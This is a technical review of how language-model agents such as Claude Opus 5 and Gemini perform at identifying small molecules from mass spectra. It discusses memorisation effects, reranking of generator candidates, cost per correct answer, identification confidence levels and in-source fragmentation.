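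PubChem's pages for 31 of the 100 compounds list the strongest peaks of a measured spectrum. Claude without tools identified 61% of those compounds and 12% of the rest, while the generators did about equally well on both groups. Among the documented compounds alone, Claude identified 72% of those with a spectrum on PubChem and 32% of those without. The percentages also imply that the one undocumented compound it got right was among the six with a spectrum there, and that it got none of the other 44. Claude may have memorised some of the listed peaks, or the compounds with spectra may be better known.

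Claude may also have recalled some molecules from their formulas alone. A model that has read about caffeine can answer "caffeine" when given C8H10N4O2, without using the spectrum. Liu and colleagues' ranking by PubChem's default order had already shown how well a molecule can be identified from its formula and how well known it is. A run without the peaks would have shown how much of Claude's 52% came from the spectrum, but the experiment didn't include one.

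Wang and colleagues gave the MassSpecGym spectra and formulas to four older models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o-mini and two versions of Llama 3, and asked for ten structures per spectrum. None of the models produced a correct structure, and almost none of their structures had the formula they had been given. Their written reasoning contradicted the final structure in 73% to 92% of cases, for instance by describing a ring that the structure did not contain. Claude Opus 5 does far better on documented compounds, but it got only one in 50 undocumented compounds right, which is hardly distinguishable from getting none right.

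The number of papers about a compound is an imperfect measure of how much a model's training data covered it. All the undocumented compounds are in PubChem, so Claude could have been trained on some of them.

### Choosing among a generator's candidates

Claude was much better at judging structures proposed by other programs than at proposing its own. When the right structure was on the generator's list, Claude put it first for 93% to 97% of documented compounds and 67% to 95% of undocumented ones. Asher and colleagues see the results for undocumented compounds as evidence of reasoning, since Claude had little to remember about them.

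The percentages correspond to these numbers of undocumented compounds, out of 50:

| Generator | Right structure on its list | Generator alone ranked it first | Claude with the generator got it right |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRIGID | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| MS-GPT | 18 | 9 | 13 |
| LSM-GEN | 20 | 16 | 19 |

With FRIGID, two of Claude's six correct answers were structures that the generator had not proposed.

So Claude beat the generators by three or four compounds. Even four gains and no losses would not be convincing, because four coin tosses all land the same way one time in eight. The improvement appears with all three generators, which makes it more believable, but they were tested on the same 50 compounds. On documented compounds the improvement is much larger and unlikely to be due to chance, but there Claude also supplied between 9 and 20 correct structures that the generator had missed, probably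 from memory.

Studies of other kinds of spectra disagree about whether language models evaluate candidate structures well. Zhuang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting LLM's Molecular Structure Elucidation with Knowledge Enhanced Tree Search Reasoning*, found that they did so poorly. The team added a separate neural network to score each candidate against the spectrum and a collection of substructures the models could consult, and reports an improvement of more than 20% for both GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. In contrast, *Enhancing Molecular Structure Elucidation with Reasoning-Capable LLMs* reports that a model trained to reason at length increased the accuracy of the top-ranked structure by 26.4% when it reordered the candidates. Newer models may well be better at this task, but the two studies used different data and candidates.

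### Why nuclear magnetic resonance is easier to interpret

Asher and colleagues designed their experiment in response to Anthropic's *Making Claude a chemist* (2026), which describes how an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, worked out structures from nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) data without any tools.

In *How Claude performs on NMR prediction and structure elucidation*, Kamber (2026), a chemist at Anthropic, tested Claude on 15 compounds from preprints posted after the model's training data ended, so it could not have memorised them. Claude received each compound's formula and lists of hydrogen and carbon peaks, and made three attempts per compound with up to three candidates per attempt. It found all eight of the simpler structures on every attempt. For the seven more complex ones, Kamber also supplied the structure of the starting material, and Claude found four on every attempt and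 the other three on two attempts out of three.

The eight simpler compounds are the better comparison with the mass spectrometry test, because a starting material often reveals much of the product's structure. Without that hint, the model could keep going over the complex compounds without settling on an answer, much as Opus 5 did with mass spectra. Eight compounds is a very small sample, and Kamber does not specify whether the right structure had to be the first of the three candidates. Even so, a model that was mostly recalling compounds should have failed on all of them.

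An NMR instrument puts the sample in a strong magnetic field and measures the radio frequencies at which its hydrogen or carbon nuclei respond. Each chemically distinct atom gives its own signal, and the signal's position depends on the atom's surroundings. In a hydrogen spectrum, the size of a signal shows how many hydrogens produced it, and the way it splits into smaller peaks shows how many hydrogens are on neighbouring atoms.

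Caffeine's ten hydrogens give four NMR signals in the ratio 3:3:3:1, for the three methyl groups and the single hydrogen on the five-membered ring. The methyl group on that ring appears near 4.0 on the NMR scale, and the other two near 3.6 and 3.4. Theophylline and paraxanthine fragment alike, but a chemist can tell them apart by seeing which of these methyl signals is missing. Chemists can read NMR signals more or less one at a time, which they cannot do with the peaks of a tandem mass spectrum.

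Su, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SpectraLLM*, compared NMR data and mass spectra more directly. They converted spectra to text and trained a language model, Qwen3, to write the matching structures. On simulated spectra from the same collection of molecules, the model's answers had an average Tanimoto similarity to the right structure of 0.42 with NMR data and 0.18 with mass spectra. On the measured mass spectra in MassSpecGym, the average was 0.15, about the same as DiffMS in their tests.

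That comparison is somewhat unfair to mass spectrometry because Su and colleagues rounded every m/z to two decimal places. At m/z 138, rounding can introduce an error of 36 ppm, many times that of a modern instrument, and it removes much of the information that distinguishes one formula from another.

NMR needs far more material than the traces a mass spectrometer can detect, so chemists cannot simply switch to it. They mostly use it on compounds they have made themselves. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes such a case, in which Claude Opus 5 processed a laboratory's raw NMR and mass spectrometry files for one sample. Claude measured the purity at 96.4%, compared with the laboratory's 96.33%, and found the molecular mass, but did not have to work out an unknown structure from fragments.

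### Comparison with Gemini's baseline

Claude's score of 2% on undocumented compounds (one correct answer in 50) is close to the score of under 4% that Google DeepMind reported for Gemini without the internet or skills. The 95% confidence interval for Claude's score runs from about 0.4% to 10.5%, so the two results are compatible. Similar results from two companies' models make it less likely that the weakness is peculiar to Claude. Gemini may have had the harder task, since 杨 describes its input as a list of peaks and does not mention a formula.

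Few papers probably discuss the 100 compounds in Google DeepMind's test, because Enamine's catalogue consists mostly of molecules that nobody has made yet, though the coverage of the test gives no publication counts. If so, Gemini's 4% baseline corresponds to Claude's result on undocumented compounds. On 100 common drugs, Gemini might have scored much higher from memory alone, and the improvement to 97% would have looked smaller.

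Both experiments also fit the explanation that the tools help by giving the model candidate structures to choose from. Gemini got its candidates from libraries and PubChem, while Claude got them from the generators. Gemini's candidates were much more likely to include the right structure, because Google DeepMind had checked that every compound was in PubChem.

### The cost per spectrum

Asher and colleagues estimated the cost of each method from the list price of Claude Opus 5 and the rental price of the computer that ran the tools. These are upper limits, averaged over all 100 compounds:

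| Method | Cost per spectrum | Top-1 | Cost per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS-GPT alone | $0.04 | 33% | $0.11 |
| LSM-GEN alone | $0.05 | 46% | $0.10 |
| Claude without tools | $1.27 | 27% | $4.70 |
| Claude with MS-GPT | $1.15 | 56% | $2.05 |
| Claude with LSM-GEN | $1.26 | 59% | $2.14 |

A correct answer from the agent costs about twenty times as much as one from a generator alone. Almost all of the agent's cost is for Claude's tokens. Adding a generator slightly reduced Claude's cost, because Claude used fewer tokens proposing and rejecting candidates.

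A laboratory that already has a generator would care more about the price of each additional correct answer. Adding Claude to MS-GPT costs about $111 more per 100 spectra and yields 23 more correct structures, or nearly $5 for each one. Adding it to LSM-GEN, which makes fewer errors to begin with, costs about $9 for each additional correct structure. For a study with 5,000 spectra, MS-GPT alone would cost about $200, and Claude with MS-GPT would cost about $5,750.

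For a real sample, Asher and colleagues therefore suggest searching a library first and then ranking database structures, which should handle most spectra. A generator alone would handle most of the rest, and the agent with a generator would work only on the few spectra that matter most to the chemist. They did not test the whole sequence, and it requires a way to recognise wrong library or database matches.

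An agent built on the GNPS2 platform gives some idea of what the last step could achieve. It combines a language model with tools for calculating formulas, listing possible structures and predicting spectra, and it checks candidates against retention time. Asher and colleagues report that it identified several previously unannotated metabolites and that later experiments confirmed the identifications.

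## What counts as an identification and how many signals lack one

The agent built on GNPS2 proposed structures that later experiments confirmed. Google DeepMind's test included no such experiments. Its agent had no physical sample to measure and could only check each structure against the spectrum and public data, which chemists don't consider enough to call a structure confirmed. EconoTimes nevertheless describes the 97% as accuracy in "identifying and verifying molecules".

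### The five confidence levels

Environmental chemists mostly use a scale that Schymanski, Jeon and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying small molecules via high resolution mass spectrometry*, proposed at the Swiss institute Eawag:

| Level | What the chemist has | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | An exact mass | The precursor's m/z, with no clear formula |
| 4 | A molecular formula | The adduct, isotope pattern and fragments leave only one formula |
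| 3 | A tentative structure | The evidence supports one or more structures but cannot exclude others |
| 2b | A probable structure | No other structure fits, but there is no published spectrum to compare |
| 2a | A probable structure | The spectrum clearly matches a library spectrum of the compound |
| 1 | A confirmed structure | A pure sample gives the same mass, MS/MS spectrum and retention time |

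Chemists call the pure sample a reference standard. *Good practices and recommendations for using and benchmarking computational metabolomics metabolite annotation* explains that if a laboratory measures the standard and the unknown with the same settings, the two spectra should be almost identical, so a simple similarity score with a strict threshold is often enough to identify the unknown. The ICEBERG team's identification of carbendazim reached level 1 this way.

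The levels grade the evidence, so a level 3 structure can be right and a level 2a structure wrong. They are also coarse. Alygizakis (2023) notes that a level alone doesn't convey how strong its evidence is, and proposes adding a score made up of identification points. *Communicating Confidence of Per- and Polyfluoroalkyl Substance Identification via High-Resolution Mass Spectrometry* (Charbonnet, McDonough and colleagues, 2022) adapted the scale to PFAS, a large family of fluorinated pollutants.

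Biologists often use an older scale from the Metabolomics Standards Initiative. Its level 1 also requires a standard, but the other levels are defined differently. Bittremieux, Wang and Dorrestein, in *The critical role that spectral libraries play in capturing the metabolomics community*, classify a library match as level 2 if it identifies a specific molecule and level 3 if it identifies only a family of molecules. So "level 3" can mean a short list of structures in a water study and a compound family in a blood study.

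### Where the agent's answers fall

On Schymanski and colleagues' scale, the agent's outputs can reach these levels:

| Output | Highest level |
|---|---|
| Library match that leaves one structure | 2a |
| PubChem structure, when the evidence excludes every other | 2b |
| PubChem structure that explains the fragments, with plausible rivals | 3 |
| Formula without a structure | 4 |

In Google DeepMind's demonstration, the agent ended with two likely structures. That result is level 3, even though the agent preferred one of them.

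A formula from a single program isn't always reliable enough for level 4. In *Open access repository-scale propagated nearest neighbor suspect spectral library for untargeted metabolomics*, Bittremieux, Avalon and colleagues (2023) calculated formulas for 87,916 spectra of unknown compounds with two programs, SIRIUS and BUDDY. The programs gave the same formula for 32,302 of them, or 37%. The calculations used MS/MS data alone, without isotope patterns, and fairly wide mass tolerances, so a careful analysis of one compound should do better.

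No output reaches level 1, because that requires measuring a reference standard in a laboratory. A benchmark can hide this because its organisers already know each compound and can mark an answer as right without a new measurement. A chemist with an unknown compound has no answer to check against, so even if an agent is right 97% of the time, each structure it proposes stays at level 2 or 3. A confidence estimate like COSMIC's or the evidence in the agent's report can help the chemist decide which structures justify buying a standard, but neither replaces measuring it.

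### Isomers that look the same

Google DeepMind acknowledges that tandem spectra cannot separate mirror-image molecules or some close isomers. Both limits apply to hexenoylcarnitine, which is carnitine (a molecule that helps cells burn fat) attached to a six-carbon fatty acid with one double bond.

Bittremieux, Wang and Dorrestein show a spectrum whose fragments clearly indicate a member of the carnitine family, but it fits 14 isomers equally well. Counting only isomers with an unbranched chain gives the same number. The double bond can be in four places. In three of them, the rest of the chain can continue on the same side of the bond (cis) or the opposite side (trans), and the fourth allows only one arrangement, which makes seven. Carnitine itself has two mirror-image forms, which doubles the total to 14.

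Mirror-image molecules have the same bonds with the same strengths, so they break in the same way. They also leave an ordinary column together, drift through a gas at the same speed and give the same ordinary NMR spectrum. The standard versions of the extra measurements that EconoTimes lists therefore don't separate them. A chemist needs something that interacts differently with left- and right-handed molecules, such as a column packed with a material of a single handedness. For hexenoylcarnitine from the human body, biology can help, since the body uses only one of carnitine's two mirror-image forms.

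The position of the double bond is easier to determine. The trans isomers 2-hexenoylcarnitine and 3-hexenoylcarnitine differ in whether the double bond is right next to the fatty acid's carbonyl group or one carbon further along. Their fragments come mostly from the carnitine part, which is the same in both.

Retention time can distinguish them if they stick to the column to different degrees. The chemist runs both standards under the same conditions as the sample and checks which one leaves the column at the same time as the unknown and with the same peak shape. A match with one standard isn't enough unless the other comes out at a different time.

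Ion mobility measures how fast an ion drifts through a gas. Bulky ions drift more slowly because they collide with more gas molecules. The measurement gives the ion's collision cross section, which depends on its shape and not on the column, so laboratories can share reference values more easily than retention times. *Illuminating the Dark Multi-Omes* (Patti, 2025) presents the technique as a way to characterise signals that conventional methods leave unidentified. But the difference in shape between two molecules as alike as these may be too small to measure.

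Given enough material, NMR would distinguish 2-hexenoylcarnitine from 3-hexenoylcarnitine. In 2-hexenoylcarnitine, the carbonyl group separates the signals of the two double-bond hydrogens, which appear at about 7.0 and 5.9 ppm, whereas in 3-hexenoylcarnitine both appear near 5.5 ppm.

Getting enough material is often the hard part. Bittremieux and colleagues found a compound in a marine cyanobacterium that was 26.015 units lighter than apratoxin A, a known natural product. They suspected two changes, the loss of a carbon atom (12.000) and the loss of a CH2 unit (14.016). They tried to isolate the compound but obtained only a partly purified fraction. NMR still showed that signals of N-methylalanine had replaced those of one building block, proline, which accounts for the missing carbon. For the CH2 unit, they relied on the MS/MS data and a comparison with related apratoxins.

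### Where the 5% and 10% come from

According to IT之家, Google DeepMind built the agent because spectral libraries annotate only about 5% of measured spectra on average, and about 10% in human samples. The numbers probably come from a 2023 paper by Bittremieux and colleagues, which gives both in its opening sentence. The researchers cite earlier work for them, but their own results support the 5%.

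They searched public data with the GNPS libraries, which then held 221,224 reference spectra. Across 1,335 data sets containing 521 million spectra, the libraries matched 5.5% on average, and half of the data sets were below 3.6%. For 72 data sets published later, the average was 5.7%. The paper reports no separate measurement for human samples, so the 10% figure is based on the earlier work.

Other estimates vary more. *Synthesis-driven reverse metabolomics reveals 3-hydroxy N-acyl amides as gut microbial molecules* gives about 14% in its January 2026 version and about 8% in its September version.

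| Data and libraries | Spectra with a match |
|---|---|
| GNPS, 2014 | 2% |
| GNPS, libraries of 2021 | 5.5% |
| The same, with "suspect" spectra added | 9.3% |
| GNPS, 2022 | 13% |
| Three major repositories, January 2026 version | about 14% |
| Three major repositories, September 2026 version | about 8% |

The suspect spectra are the 87,916 for which Bittremieux and colleagues calculated formulas. Each comes from an unknown compound that closely resembles a known one, and its entry gives the known compound's name and the mass difference. A match to one of these spectra usually identifies only a family of compounds. In data from 514 human brains, the suspect spectra raised the number of distinct annotations from 1,305 to 5,184, but most of the new ones identify only a family. The 13% for 2022 may also include matches to suspect spectra, because GNPS's spectrum count that year was about 90,000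 higher than its count without propagated annotations.

The low percentages partly reflect which compounds the libraries cover. Bittremieux, Wang and Dorrestein point out that laboratories measure compounds they can buy, so human faecal samples give many matches to drugs and few to molecules made by gut microbes. About two-thirds of the positive-mode spectra in MoNA and GNPS are of protonated molecules. If a familiar compound picks up a less common ion instead of a proton, its spectrum may have no match even though the molecule is in the library.

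The percentages count spectra, and one molecule can produce several, so they don't mean that 95% of the molecules in a sample are unknown.

### Fragments that form too early

Some ions break in the ion source, where electrospray charges them, before the instrument selects a precursor. The instrument then treats the fragment like an intact molecule. For example, if caffeine loses methyl isocyanate in the source, the instrument may select the resulting ion at m/z 138.0662 and record its MS/MS spectrum. An agent that mistook this ion for a protonated molecule would calculate the formula C6H7N3O, which is also the formula of the tuberculosis drug isoniazid. PubChem would return isoniazid and its isomers, even though the sample may contain none of them.

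Giera, Aisporna and colleagues (2024) argued in *The hidden impact of in-source fragmentation in metabolic and chemical mass spectrometry* that in-source fragments explain much of the "dark metabolome", the unidentified signals in biological samples. They used METLIN's spectra of 931,000 standards, measured with the collision energy set to zero, so any fragments should have formed before the collision step. Siuzdak and Giera later wrote in The Analytical Scientist that these fragments made up about 70% of the detected peaks, counting fragments with at least 5% relative intensity.

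In *Discovery of metabolites prevails amid in-source fragmentation*, El Abiead, Rutz and colleagues (2025) replied that nobody could check the 70% because neither the data nor the method details were available. Earlier studies had put the share at 2% to 25% of detected ions. The team reprocessed public data on about 30,000 standards and found a median of zero to two in-source fragments per compound, depending on ion type. The median fragment had 1% of its precursor's intensity. Molecules with two or more OH groups broke more easily, and their strongest fragment had a median intensity of 16%.

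The two results differ less than they appear to. If every standard gave one intact ion and two fragments, two-thirds of the peaks would be fragments. A commentator in The Analytical Scientist notes that about 11,000 of the 24,419 protonated compounds in El Abiead and colleagues' data had one or two in-source fragments, and concludes that such fragments are common in standards.

The disagreement matters more for real samples. Most compounds in them are present in smaller amounts, so a fragment with 1% of its precursor's intensity will often be too weak to detect. Giera and colleagues' figure comes from standards, so it does not measure how many signals in blood or faeces are fragments.

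El Abiead and colleagues examined a biological sample, a human faecal reference material from NIST. They grouped signals that appeared at the same point in the chromatography run with the same peak shape, because an in-source fragment must appear at the same time as its parent. This gave 1,485 groups, each probably representing one molecule. At least one signal had a library match in 260 groups (18%), leaving 1,225 (82%) with no match.

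This is better evidence about samples than the 70%, but an unnamed group may be a compound that is in PubChem but has no library spectrum, rather than a new molecule. The team also has an interest in the outcome, as several members own shares in related companies and one, Sebastian Böcker, co-founded the company that sells SIRIUS. Siuzdak, on the other side, bases his argument on a database that his own laboratory built.

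### Reactions in the spray

*The Missing Piece in the Dark Metabolome Puzzle?* (Strachan, 2026) describes another source of false signals, which Richard Zare, Xiaowei Song and colleagues proposed in 2026. Molecules can react in the tiny droplets of the electrospray and form compounds that were never in the sample. The researchers sprayed a solution of 70 known metabolites and counted 1,744 ions after removing background signals. Only 113 of these were the metabolites with an added proton or sodium ion, although those 113 accounted for about half of the total signal.

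When the researchers moved the spray farther from the instrument's inlet, the signals from many of the extra ions became stronger. That fits reactions in the droplets, which had more time to occur while the droplets were in the air. Some of the extra ions were heavier than the original metabolites, so fragmentation alone could not have produced them.

Pieter Dorrestein, who worked on the reply to Giera, doubts that the effect is as large in ordinary studies. Zare's team sprayed the metabolites together, whereas a chromatography column separates most compounds before they reach the spray, so two molecules can react in a droplet only if they leave the column at the same time. Dorrestein also objects that the spray was unusually far from the inlet. These are good reasons not to extrapolate directly from the 1,744 ions to a blood sample, but they do not rule out reactions with the solvent, which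 is always present.

### How many molecules an agent could name

Suppose a study yields spectra of 5,000 different ions and libraries match 5% of them. The number of intact molecules among the other 4,750 depends heavily on which estimate of in-source fragmentation applies:

| Share of in-source fragments | Ions left for the agent to identify |
|---|---|
| 2%, the lowest earlier estimate | 4,655 |
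| 25%, the highest earlier estimate | about 3,560 |
| 70%, Giera and colleagues' figure for standards | 1,425 |

Different adducts of the same molecule would reduce the number of separate molecules further in every row.

The faecal sample gives a more realistic upper limit because El Abiead and colleagues had already grouped the signals. The libraries named 260, and an agent could add at most 1,225, nearly five times as many. It would add fewer if molecules are missing from PubChem, spectra are poor or some groups are artefacts that the grouping missed. Most of the added names would be at level 3.

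Even if the lower estimates are right, plenty of useful work remains, but removing artefacts first becomes more important. Siuzdak worries that students and postdocs spend time trying to identify molecules that do not exist in the organism. An agent that can propose a structure for every spectrum could make this worse. The workflow that IT之家 describes starts from individual spectra and has no step for grouping signals by retention time and peak shape, so a chemist would have to group them with other software before giving the spectra to the agent.
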